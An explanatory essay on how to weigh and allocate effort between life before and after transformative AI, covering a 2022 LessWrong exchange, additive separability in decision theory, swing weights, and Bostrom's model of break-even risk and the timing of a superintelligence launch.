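# Value before and after transformative AI: how to divide it, weigh it and allocate effort

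## Where the two-period formula comes from

People who expect artificial intelligence to transform the world within their lifetime have to decide how much of today's effort should go to life before that change and how much to what follows it. One way to approach this is to treat total value as a weighted sum of two parts, how well things go before the change and how well they go after it. This version of the idea goes back to a comment that a pseudonymous user posted in July 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. The comment is only a few paragraphs long, but judging it takes some decision theory and moral philosophy, as well as a view of how AI will develop.

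Many people first face the question as one about money. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported that Soares has paid nothing into his retirement account for about ten years. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as its makers intend, and he thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left. Three weeks later, Annapurna (2026), in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, asked LessWrong's readers whether they had stopped saving, cut their working hours or brought forward things they wanted to do before superintelligence arrives. Both early replies were inclined against such changes. One reader wrote that somebody who sees an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the 20% chance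 of having a whole life ahead. The other thought that hurrying through a list of experiences makes sense only if superintelligence would take some of them away.

The dilemma is older than AI. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that nuclear strategists at the RAND Corporation were known for not saving for old age, since they expected to die before they could use the money. He thinks the risk of nuclear war should not radically change how a person acts unless that person's actions affect the risk.

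How urgent this is depends on when the change comes, and forecasts differ by decades. In one of the earlier forecasts, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, AI will do research so well that a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones. Other forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. As of February 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expects AGI later. Its median member gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that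 to happen in 2050 if it happens at all. On average, the same experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact will match or exceed that of agriculture. These forecasts use different thresholds, so they conflict less than their dates suggest. On any of them, someone who is thirty today has a fair chance of living through the change.

### Transformative AI, utility and marginal effect

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky wrote this definition for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Because the definition leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky also listed developments that would probably qualify. AI might do everything human scientists do in developing another technology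 that then causes such a transition. It might perform the tasks behind most of the full-time jobs that existed in 2016, or behind more than half of the world's wages, for about what it costs to hire people. Or a technology built on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might drive the transition by itself.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019), Muehlhauser found that most people who encountered the definition underestimated the scale of change it requires, perhaps because they had heard of a "fourth industrial revolution", a term for something much smaller. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The industrial revolution shifted them far more than the Black Death or either world war did.

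Karnofsky takes his definition of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses the word for an intellect far better than humans at nearly everything of interest. According to LessWrong's *Transformative AI* page, "transformative" refers to effects on the world, while "superintelligent" refers to what a system can do. An AI could therefore transform the world by greatly speeding up a few sciences while remaining poor at much else, and a superintelligence that nobody had yet used would not have transformed anything. Superintelligence is still the strongest case of transformative AI, and the one most people in the 2022 discussion had in mind.

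The transition date, T, is when transformative AI arrives. Nobody knows when that will be, and it may be a stretch of years without clear boundaries, as the industrial revolution was. The earlier period is the time before T, and the later period is the time after it.

The remaining terms come from decision theory. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Briggs 2014), an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it as a measure of how far an outcome is "preferred, or preferable, to the alternatives". People rarely know what their acts will lead to, so they need a way to compare gambles. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to Briggs, the basic rule of the theory is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. A project with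 a 10% chance of yielding 100 units and a 90% chance of yielding nothing has an expected value of 10 units, so it beats a sure gain of 8.

A marginal effect is the change in value from one more unit of effort. Effort spent on something more important can have a smaller marginal effect. Health matters more than a clean kitchen, but a healthy person with a filthy kitchen will probably gain more from an hour of cleaning than from an hour at the doctor's. Similarly, someone might think the later period is vastly more important and still find that their next hour of effort does more good if they spend it on improving the earlier one.

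### The exchange of July 2022

In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Anna Salamon (2022) described people worried about AI who called it an emergency and put parts of their normal lives on hold. She argued that whether this makes sense depends on how long the emergency will last and how well a person knows what would help. Skipping a night's sleep may be sensible for someone with five hours to fix a problem, but it is a poor plan for someone with a year. Overwork at a dull job may be worth it for someone who knows that the next mortgage payment will save the house.

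Salamon thought AI risk was unlike either of those cases. She would not have been surprised if the most dangerous time was two years away, or more than thirty, and she thought nobody had an accurate map of how to make AI safe. She therefore advised most people not to burn themselves out, because she thought broad abilities would probably serve them better. She was also unhappy to see people set aside their hopes of love and children because of AI risk.

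Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Soares at MIRI, replied that he loved the post and was not arguing against romance or children. He objected that many posts of the kind, and to some degree hers, treated AI and daily life as "more or less two different magisteria". The word recalls the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who called science and religion non-overlapping magisteria, meaning that neither has authority in the other's domain. Bensinger thought that ordinary plans and the arrival of AI belong to one world. Parents who want their children to grow up therefore have a stake in whether AI kills them.

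Salamon agreed that there is only one world in the end, but added that many people reason and feel as though there were several, and that anyone giving advice has to take this into account.

The pseudonymous commenter, who posts as "cat from /dev/null", then answered Bensinger. After a request to be "a bit theoretical for a moment", the commenter proposed to think of utility as a sum:

U = a·Ua + b·Ub

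### What the symbols mean

U is the total a person wants to maximize. Ua is the utility of how things go after the transition, and Ub is the utility of how they go before it, so the letters can stand for "after" and "before". The scaling weights a and b set how much one unit of each period's utility adds to the total.

The commenter added in brackets that both utilities must be on scales of similar magnitude, so that a and b alone express relative importance. Suppose someone measures the earlier period in good years for their family and the later period in billions of flourishing lives. If they switch to counting single lives, every value of Ua grows a billionfold, and a has to shrink by the same factor to keep their choices the same, even though what they care about hasn't changed. Without the condition, a listener would learn nothing about the person's priorities from hearing only that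 a is smaller than b.

Suppose instead that 0 is the worst outcome the person takes seriously in each period and 100 is the best. Then a = 3 and b = 1 means that improving the later period from worst to best matters three times as much as doing the same for the earlier one. Weights of 30 and 10 would lead to the same choices, since only the ratio matters. The comment doesn't specify this scale. "Similar magnitudes" could refer to the range of possible outcomes or to typical outcomes, and a scale from 0 to 100 is only one way to meet the condition.

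Suppose a person can spend the coming year in one of two ways. Staying close to family and work would raise the earlier period by 10 points and leave the later one unchanged. Joining a research project would not change the earlier period but would have a 10% chance of raising the later one by 40 points, an expected gain of 4. At equal weights, the first plan scores higher, at 10 to 4. At a = 3 and b = 1, the research project scores higher, at 12 to 10. The two plans score the same when a is two and a half times b.

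Probabilities enter this sum through the expected values of Ua and Ub, not through the weights. For example, Soares stopped saving for a pension because he thinks he will probably not live to use it, though he may care about a comfortable old age as much as anyone else. Someone with the same weights who expected to live that long would keep saving.

### Caring about a period and working for it

The comment makes two further claims. One is that nobody can argue about the shape of Ua and Ub, or about the factors people choose, "because there's no arguing about utility functions". This follows a common use of decision theory, in which utilities record a person's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* article explains that to prefer one option to another, in this sense, is to consider it more desirable or more choice-worthy. If someone on reflection ranks the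 next thirty years of family life above anything that might happen after superintelligence, and their rankings are consistent, the theory contains no premise from which to prove them wrong.

The commenter used this to compare two social environments. Bensinger seemed to want one that pushes everyone to act as if a were far greater than b. The commenter preferred one with room for people who weight the two periods about equally or put the earlier one first. The commenter expected a successful AI safety project to look like a network of people with these different weights, cooperating for mutual benefit. Bensinger replied that he wasn't asking anyone to make a sacrifice, since staying alive was in his own interest.

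The claim about utility functions is too strong. Briggs's definition covers what is "preferable" as well as what a person prefers, and moral philosophers often argue about what is preferable. Some hold that a person who gives future generations no weight is making a mistake, even if that person's rankings are consistent. The commenter also conceded, in another bracket, that people can be very bad at picturing Ua. A person who has badly misimagined the later period may state weights that do not match their own preferences, and a friend could sensibly try to persuade them to change those weights.

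The commenter also distinguishes what a person cares about from what their actions suggest. AI safety research and awareness campaigns look like work for Ua, while having children and paying for their education looks like work for Ub. But someone who cares almost entirely about the later period might sleep well, see friends and learn a trade because that keeps them useful for decades. A parent who cares only about their own children might go into AI safety to keep those children alive. Someone who knew exactly how these two people spent their time could easily assign the weights the wrong way round.

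On this reading, Salamon had argued that much of what looks like work for the earlier period also helps the later one, and the commenter agreed. Bensinger had argued that work for the later period also helps the earlier one, but the commenter was much more sceptical of this, and compared the price of a better college with what the same money could do about AI risk. The disagreement was about the effects of effort, which evidence can inform even if nobody can argue about how to weigh the two periods.

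The comment is an informal forum reply, not a theory. The commenter wanted a convenient way to state a disagreement, and did not derive the sum or estimate either weight. The commenter also did not explain how to handle a transition whose date is unknown, or a good, such as a child's life, that begins in one period and continues into the next.

Anyone who wants to plan by the formula therefore has to ask whether value can be divided at a date, or whether the value of the later period depends on what happened in the earlier one. If it can be divided, they need to know what a and b measure and whether anything besides taste can determine them. Then they have to work out what the weights imply for how they spend the next year's time and money.

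## When a total can be divided at a date

Total value can be split into a sum over two periods only if events in one period don't change how much the other is worth. Economists call this property additive separability. Saving £50 on heating is worth £50 whatever a household spends on food, so its bills are additively separable. The value of a dinner isn't, because how much a wine adds depends on the dish. Whether value before and after transformative AI is separable depends on a person's own values, and decision theorists have developed questions that help people work this out.

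### Independence across time

Economists came to the problem by studying saving, which they usually model by adding up a person's utility year by year, with less weight on later years. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, derived impatience from a few simple postulates, one of which is "the absence of intertemporal complementarity". Two goods are complements if having one makes the other worth more. Under this postulate, if two plans share either their first year or all their later years, the shared part does not affect how the plans rank.

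*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) illustrates how strong this assumption is. If it held, someone choosing between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight would not care whether they ate Italian food last night. Neither of the economists most responsible for the model thought people behaved this way. Paul Samuelson, who introduced the model in 1937, later wrote that the wine he drank yesterday could be expected to affect how he traded wine against milk today. Koopmans conceded that he could not claim the assumption was very realistic.

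The restaurant problem shrinks if we add utilities rather than meals, since the utility of tonight's dinner can already reflect boredom with pasta. But as Frederick and colleagues point out, adding utilities can't reflect a preference about the pattern of utility over time, such as preferring a steady life to one with large swings and the same total. In the two-period sum with equal weights, a history that goes from misery to bliss scores the same as one that goes from bliss to misery.

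Koopmans's result also gives less support to the two-period sum than it might seem to. He worked with an endless series of periods and assumed stationarity. As *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) explains, stationarity means that if two plans begin with the same year, dropping that year and moving everything else one year earlier leaves their ranking unchanged. With this assumption, the paper derives the whole sum using only a weak form of independence, between the first two periods. Someone who splits history at transformative AI has only two periods and no reason to treat them as interchangeable.

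### Why two components need more than independence

With three or more components, independence is nearly enough to ensure that the total can be written as a sum of the components' values. With exactly two, it falls much further short, as Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013) explain in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*. For two periods, each measured by how well it goes, independence holds as long as a person always prefers a better earlier period, whatever the later one is like, and a better later period, whatever the earlier one is like. Many people who do not think additively would meet this condition.

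Suppose someone scores a history by adding the values of the two periods, then adding the smaller value again as a bonus for balance. A history worth 0 before the transition and 3 after it, written 0/3, scores 3. So does 1/1, because 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The histories 1/5 and 2/3 both score 7.

Now try to reproduce these rankings with a pure sum, giving every level of each period any number at all:

- Since 0/3 ties with 1/1, before-0 plus after-3 must equal before-1 plus after-1.
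- Since 1/5 ties with 2/3, before-1 plus after-5 must equal before-2 plus after-3.
- Adding the two equations and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves before-0 plus after-5 equal to before-2 plus after-1.

Every additive scoring therefore gives 0/5 and 2/1 the same score, but the person in the example gives 0/5 a score of 5 and 2/1 a score of 4. No choice of scales or weights can turn their values into a sum, even though they always prefer more value in each period.

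The Thomsen condition requires that two ties of this kind imply the third. Double cancellation requires the same with "at least as good as" in place of the ties. According to Wakker (1991), in *Additive Representation for Equally Spaced Structures*, the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1960 that independence and a weaker condition, the hexagon condition, are together enough for an additive representation when there are two components and preferences are continuous.

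Abdellaoui and Gonzales also assume that a change in one component can make up for a change in the other, and that enough equal steps in one component will cover any gap. The preferences of some people who worry about AI may violate these assumptions. No finite weights a and b can represent the preferences of someone who would refuse any improvement in the earlier period, however large, if it made the later period even slightly worse.

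### The two-gamble test

The histories considered so far have been certain, but choices about AI are gambles. A person can rank all certain histories by adding the values of the two periods and still care whether the periods succeed or fail together. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence, Trade-Offs, and Transformations in Bivariate Utility Functions*, defined independence through indifference between 50-50 gambles. He proved that when it holds, the utility of two variables is a function of one plus a function of the other.

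Applied to the transition, the test compares two tosses of a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | good before, good after | bad before, bad after |
| Gamble 2 | good before, bad after | bad before, good after |

Each period has a 50% chance of going well in either gamble. If good counts as 1 and bad as 0, Gamble 1 is worth half of (a + b) and Gamble 2 is worth half of b plus half of a. These are equal, so anyone whose values fit the two-period sum is indifferent between the gambles, whatever weights they give the periods. The coin also removes any causal link between the periods, so someone who prefers Gamble 1 because good times tend to lead to more good times is not judging the gambles as described.

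Someone who maximizes expected total well-being, summed over everyone who ever lives, values a million good lives after the transition the same whether or not the million lives before it went well.

Someone who wants to be sure that at least part of history goes well will choose Gamble 2. A common attitude to one's own lifespan leads to the same choice. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that few people would take a coin flip that doubles their remaining years on heads and kills them on tails. Some of his calculations therefore give extra years less value the longer a life already is. For a person with that attitude, the years after the transition are worth less if many good years came before it, which additive separability rules out.

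Others will choose Gamble 1 because they see the periods as complements. They may feel that a wonderful future would not console them for the ruin of everyone they knew, and that a good present would lose much of its point if extinction followed.

Abdellaoui and Gonzales, following the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, give a formula that covers all three attitudes. It applies when a person's attitude to gambles within one period does not depend on how the other period goes. With both periods on a scale from 0 to 1, and in simplified notation, it is

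U = p·Ub + q·Ua + r·Ub·Ua, where p + q + r = 1.

The last term, r, is the interaction between the periods. Gamble 1 is worth 0.5 and Gamble 2 is worth half of (p + q), so they tie only if r is zero. If p and q are each 0.4 and r is 0.2, the periods are complements and Gamble 2 is worth only 0.4. If r is negative, the periods are substitutes and Gamble 2 is worth more than Gamble 1.

Economists have run a version of this test with money. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion*, gave a representative sample of Danish adults 40 choices between lotteries that paid out at two dates, from two weeks to twelve months apart. The subjects tended to prefer a large payment at one date and a small one at the other to risking two small ones. The researchers concluded that an additive function does not describe such preferences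 well. Lanier, Miao and colleagues (2020), in *Intertemporal Consumption with Risk*, also found strong evidence of this preference, using a method that assumes less about the form of people's utility.

Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, found more varied preferences. They had subjects value each gamble as a sure sum of money today, rather than choose between the gambles directly. The average subject disliked having the two payments rise and fall together, but between 29% and 46% of subjects were indifferent, and between 21% and 31% preferred the payments to move together.

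Choices about small sums a few months apart are weak evidence of how people compare whole eras, and a majority preference would not settle which history is better. Still, the experiments suggest that indifference to correlation between dates is common, though it can't be assumed. Rohde and Yu also explain how a person can adopt this indifference without noticing. Someone who values the gamble at each date and then adds the values never considers how the dates are correlated, whereas someone who values each complete history and then weights it by its probability does. The two-period formula makes it natural to estimate Ua and Ub separately, which is the first procedure.

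### Lives that cross the date

Many people alive today may live through the transition, so dividing value at that date would split their lives in two. In *Weighing Lives* (2004), the philosopher John Broome argues that the value of what happens at one time depends on what happens at other times, because it matters how long people live. If everyone died painlessly on the eve of the transition and equally many, equally happy new people replaced them the next morning, the world would contain as much well-being at every moment as if the first group had lived on. Adding up well-being across times would therefore show no loss, though most people would see a terrible one. Broome prefers to add up the value of whole lives.

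David Velleman objects in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that how good a life is does not follow from how good its moments are. He compares two people who each have ten unhappy years of marriage followed by happiness. One divorces and finds happiness with someone else. The other stays, and the difficult years become the foundation of a good marriage. The two may be equally well off at each moment, but Velleman thinks the second life may be better because later events gave the bad years a different meaning.

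A parent whose child grows up across the transition faces both problems. Suppose a girl practises the violin for years before the transition, which lowers her childhood happiness by 3 points, and her playing afterwards brings her 5 points. Adding the two periods gives 2. A parent who agrees with Velleman may think that the playing redeems the practice, so the practice no longer counts as a loss and the total is 5. The extra 3 points come only from how the two periods fit together. If the girl never gets to play as an adult, both ways of counting give a loss of 3.

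Someone could defend the sum by counting the extra 3 points in the later period, on the grounds that the redemption happens then. The arithmetic always works, because one can subtract the value of the earlier period from the value of the whole history and call the rest the value of the later one. But then Ua no longer measures how good life after the transition is, and nobody can estimate Ua without first knowing what came before.

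A better defence of dividing the total is that, if humanity survives, nearly everyone who lives after the transition may be born after it. Those lives don't cross the date, so someone who counts them all equally can add the periods with little error. The defence doesn't work for a parent who cares mostly about their own children, since every life they have in mind crosses the date. This is awkward for the 2022 commenter, who wanted to accommodate people who put family life first.

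The best reason to add anyway is that most choices make only a small difference. Suppose that p and q in the formula above are 0.4 and r is 0.2. Improving the earlier period by 0.01 is then worth 0.004 if the later period is as bad as possible and 0.006 if it is as good as possible. A person who puts the later period's expected value at 0.5 can use the middle figure, 0.005, as long as the improvement is equally likely however the later period goes. This amounts to using a sum with a weight of 0.5 on the earlier period. The weight will change as the person's expectations change, but it is accurate enough for deciding how to spend a year or a donation, though not for a choice that could move either period from one extreme to the other, such as whether humanity should build superintelligence at all.

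### Separate values, connected causes

Even someone who passes the two-gamble test perfectly can't plan for the two periods separately. Additive separability concerns what the periods are worth. It leaves open how far one of them causes the other, and the earlier period causes nearly everything about the start of the later one. A formula that makes room for this is

V = E[(flow of value up to T) + S(x)].

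The flow is the value of life as it happens, added up from today until the transition date T. It includes this year's friendships and illnesses, and the school years of children who are young now. The state of the world at T is x, which covers everything carried over from the earlier period, including who is alive, what they know, which institutions work, who controls the most powerful AI systems and how reliably those systems do what people intend. S(x) is the value of everything that can be expected to follow from that state, given how people and machines are likely to act from then on. E is the expected value over all the ways things might go. The formula has no a or b because both terms are in the same unit, so any weights are already included in them.

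An action can change V in several ways. Treating a disease next year raises the flow, while AI safety research may improve x but add little to the flow. Suppose a government diverts resources worth 5 points of flow to safety, which raises the chance of handing over a well-governed world from 50% to 55%. If that world is worth 200 points and the alternative is worth nothing, the expected value of S(x) rises by 10 and V rises by 5. The whole gain comes from the later period, even though the government acted in the earlier one.

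An action can also move T. Delaying AI lets the flow continue for longer, which may be good or bad, and may also change x. Expectations about the later period can also affect the earlier one. Soares, for example, stopped paying into his pension because of what he expects to happen.

How much x has to contain depends on whether value is separable. Epstein (1983) observes that with an additive utility function, a planner who revises a plan partway through has to consider the assets accumulated so far, but past consumption makes no direct difference. For the transition, x can therefore leave out how happy people were before T, except where that has left a trace, such as poor health or a grudge between two countries. Someone persuaded by Broome or Velleman must also include whether the people alive after T are the same people as before, and what those people gave up to get there. V can still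 be written as a sum, but it is no longer additively separable, because the value of the later period depends on the past directly and not just through the traces it left.

### When nobody knows the date

T is uncertain, so the expected value has to average over possible dates as well as outcomes. The 2026 forecasts described earlier range from even odds of AGI by 2033 to an expert median of 2050. Suppose the transition is equally likely to come in three, seven or twenty-four years, and a project yields one point a year from the end of year five until the transition. The project yields nothing in the first case, 2 points in the second and 19 in the third, an average of 7. Someone who planned for the average date, a little over eleven years away, would expect about 6. The handed-over state also depends on the date, since the world would probably be less prepared for a transition in three years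 than for one in twenty-four.

The transition may also lack a precise date. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on capability. If they are right, AGI could arrive well before the transition. Karnofsky's definition concerns effects on the world, so a forecast for AGI might date only the beginning of a long process.

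Bostrom accepts that superintelligence may come through many small advances and deployments rather than a single launch. He uses one launch date in his models because it makes the structure easier to see, and he expects the same considerations to apply to more complicated cases. He also divides the time before launch into the time until AGI is ready to deploy and any deliberate pause after that, so even his simplified model has two dates at which a total could be divided.

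Whether his reply also works for the two-period split depends on what the split is used for. Suppose one person puts the transition in 2032 and another in 2036, and each of the four years between is worth one point. If both measure all value in the same unit and count it equally, they get the same total, even though the first includes those four points in S(x) and the second includes them in the flow.

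If the two periods have different weights, the total depends on the date that divides them. Suppose a year after the transition counts three times as much as a year before it. The same four years are then worth 12 points to the first person, who places them after the transition, and 4 to the second, who places them before it, although they agree about everything that will happen. Someone who gives the later period more weight just because it comes later therefore has to defend a particular date, or let the weight rise gradually over the years of the transition. If the weights differ only because the two periods are measured in different units, the disputed years can be converted from one unit to the other without changing the total.

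The split also still works for projects whose benefits fall clearly on one side. A holiday next summer belongs to the earlier period on almost any forecast, and rules for governing other star systems belong to the later one. But a four-year degree that starts in 2027 and brings benefits over the following two decades doesn't fit clearly into either period. To value it, a student has to estimate what it would be worth in each year of those decades, given how far the transition might have progressed by then.

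## What the weights measure and what sets them

The weights a and b mean nothing until the unit is fixed, because multiplying every value of Ua by ten and dividing a by ten leaves every choice the same. The zero point doesn't matter, since adding 50 to every value of Ua raises every option's total by the same amount and keeps their order unchanged.

### Swing weights

Decision analysts usually solve this problem by asking people to compare swings from worst to best. *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* (Parnell and Trainor, 2009) quotes a 1976 passage in which Keeney and Raiffa ask a person to imagine everything at its worst level and then choose what to raise to its best. For the transition, the person says which period they would rather move from worst to best, and how much more that move is worth than the other one. The answers give a and b, which analysts call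 swing weights, on the worst-to-best scale described earlier.

On this scale, saying that a is much greater than b implies specific trades between the two periods. If a is a hundred times b, shifting one percentage point of probability from the worst later period to the best is worth as much as turning the worst earlier period into the best. Someone with those weights would accept the worst earlier period they can seriously imagine, instead of the best, in return for two such points. Many people who say that the later period matters vastly more would hesitate at that trade. If they would refuse it, their ratio of a to b is lower than a hundred.

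A swing weight also depends on how far apart the worst and best levels are. Suppose two people care equally about everyone who will live after the transition. One thinks the worst that could happen is a century of bad government, and the other thinks it is extinction. The second person will state a larger *a*, even if they would both agree on the value of any outcome described in detail. They disagree about which outcomes are possible, so evidence about AI could bring their weights together.

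People tend to overlook the range of possible outcomes when they rate importance. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments that compared three ways of asking for weights. When subjects rated importance directly, their weights did not change with the range. When they compared swings or made trade-offs, the weights did change, though less than they should have. Someone who calls the later period "ten times as important" might therefore give the same figure whether it offered them twenty extra years of life or a thousand. Parnell and Trainor, who taught systems engineering at West Point, found that students who said they understood swing weights would still go back to rating importance on any measure they thought they understood.

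### What goes into the ratio

Suppose a person measures both periods in years of good life and treats no life at all as the worst level of each. The swing for each period is then the most such years it could contain. Ten years with 8 billion people contain 80 billion years of life. A thousand years with 10 billion people contain 10 trillion, which is 125 times as many. If life after the transition is also twice as good, the ratio rises to 250:1.

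Those figures include people who have not been born. Someone who counts only people alive today has to leave them out, along with the years after the transition for anyone who dies before it. The chance of living to see the later period can go into either the weight or the expected value of Ua, but including it in both counts it twice.

Two other attitudes usually shrink the ratio: pure time preference, which means caring less about something only because it happens later, and the view that extra life has diminishing returns, so that the thousandth year of a life adds less than the fortieth. The ratio depends most on whether possible people count, because this determines whether the value of the later period includes only the remaining lives of a few billion people or every life that might follow.

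### Bostrom's model for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only how things go for people who already exist. Without superintelligence, he assumes the average person lives another 40 years, roughly the world life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of just over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes medicine will hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If the launch fails, he assumes everyone dies immediately.

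If the probability of failure is x, launching gives (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, and never launching gives 40. Launching gives more if 1 − x is greater than 40/1,400, or about 3%, so the break-even risk is about 97%.

The general version has four quantities. The annual death rate is m0 without superintelligence and m1 after a successful launch, and the quality of a year of life is q0 and q1 in the same two cases. Someone with a constant death rate m can expect 1/m more years, so their remaining life is worth q/m. Launching is better for existing people if

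x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0).

If R is the value of the life after a successful launch divided by the value of the life without one, the break-even risk is 1 − 1/R. If quality of life is the same in both cases, R is 35 and the break-even risk is about 97.1%. Bostrom finds that doubling q1, the quality of life after launch, raises this to 98.6%, and that making life ten times as good raises it to 99.7%. These figures are high mainly because of the assumption about lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years to a life, the break-even risk would be 33% at equal quality and 67% if life became twice as good.

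The ratio of 35:1 differs from a divided by b because the 40 years are a whole remaining life without superintelligence, while the earlier period ends at the transition. If the transition is ten years away, then at the same death rates the average person can expect about 9 years before it. They have a 78% chance of reaching it, and so about 1,090 expected years afterwards if it goes well. The ratio between the periods is then more than 120:1. Even if nobody's values change, it rises as the transition approaches, because less of the earlier period is left.

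### The effect of discounting

Bostrom next allows for people caring less about later years. At a pure discount rate of 3%, a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year today. The value of a remaining life becomes q/(m + 0.03), because each future year is discounted both for the chance that the person won't live to see it and for being later.

Bostrom uses this expression to study when to launch. He doesn't apply it to the choice between launching now and never launching, but it can be used for that too. If quality of life is the same, a life without superintelligence is worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or about 18.2 discounted years, and a life after a successful launch is worth 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or about 32.6. The ratio falls from 35:1 to about 1.8:1, and the break-even risk falls from 97% to about 44%. This fits Bostrom's results for a world in which waiting makes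 AI no safer, where, at the same discount rate, the best choice is to launch at once if the risk is 20% and never to launch if it is 50%.

The assumptions about AI and medicine are the same in both calculations. At a 3% discount rate, even an endless life is worth only 33 discounted years, so whether superintelligence would let people live for 1,400 years or for ever hardly affects the result.

Bostrom represents diminishing returns to extra life with a curvature of 0.26, a typical value in health economics research. Utility then grows with life-years raised to the power 0.74, so doubling the length of a life makes it only about 67% better. The table shows how these assumptions change the choice between now and never. The three undiscounted risks are Bostrom's, and the other three follow from his formulas.

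| Assumptions | Value of life with superintelligence : without | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, equal quality | 35 : 1 | 97% |
| 1,400 years, twice the quality | 70 : 1 | 98.6% |
| 60 years, equal quality | 1.5 : 1 | 33% |
| 1,400 years, equal quality, 3% discount | 1.8 : 1 | 44% |
| 1,400 years, twice the quality, 3% discount | 3.6 : 1 | 72% |
| The same with curvature 0.26 | 2.6 : 1 | 61% |

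The break-even risk also depends on age. With a 3% discount and equal quality, it is about 76% for someone who expects ten more years without superintelligence and about 34% for someone who expects sixty. Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He adds that a society that gives priority to the worst-off would have reason to launch earlier than one that adds up everyone's interests.

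The "full cup" view, as Bostrom calls it, is a more extreme form of diminishing returns, on which a life is complete at about seventy and further years add little. On this view, superintelligence would benefit a thirty-year-old who expects to reach seventy anyway mainly by improving their quality of life. Bostrom suspects that the view appeals to people because old age now often brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Those patients clearly valued more life, but the value of a few extra years at eighty-five is weak evidence about the value of living past 1,200.

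### When waiting is an option

The most realistic alternative to launching AI now or never is to wait while researchers make it safer. Bostrom models this by assuming that the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year while people continue to die at the ordinary rate. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth every year, and the discount rate is 3%, the best wait is 11.3 years when life after a successful launch is as good as life before it, and 6.7 years when it is twice as good.

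Further gains in the quality of later life change the best wait less and less. By Bostrom's formula, the best wait is 4.1 years if later life is ten times as good, and it never drops below 3.6 years, however good later life becomes. Once life before the launch contributes almost nothing to the total, all that matters is the chance of reaching a good life after it, and a short wait still improves that chance. Someone whose ratio is a thousand to one should therefore choose practically the same wait as someone whose ratio is a million to one.

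Discounting can also lengthen or shorten the best wait, so a high discount rate alone doesn't determine whether someone should want to hurry. If life is equally good before and after launch, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3, because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add. If life after launch is ten times as good, the same rate shortens the best wait from about 9.1 years to 4.1, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

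Diminishing returns make people more cautious. With twice the quality and a 3% discount rate, a curvature of 0.26 lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4. If the initial risk is 20%, the same curvature turns an immediate launch into a wait of about a year.

### Objections to the model

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, criticizes Bostrom's paper. He finds it troubling that Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to found longtermism, considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for another paper. Bostrom can answer that he is only working out what one moral view implies, but Häggström thinks writers are responsible for which calculations they publish first.

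Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts well-being and mostly ignores what people want. He expects that the average person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would not accept even 1%. He offers no survey to support this, but if he is right, people either value long lives much less than Bostrom's model assumes or care about things it leaves out.

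His third objection is that the paper doesn't address consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. This objection has little to do with the weights, since someone could accept every number in the model and still deny that a company may take the risk on their behalf. When a LessWrong reader complained that the model gives the people affected no say, Bostrom answered that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision no matter who ought to make it, which defends the calculation without showing that anyone has permission to act on it.

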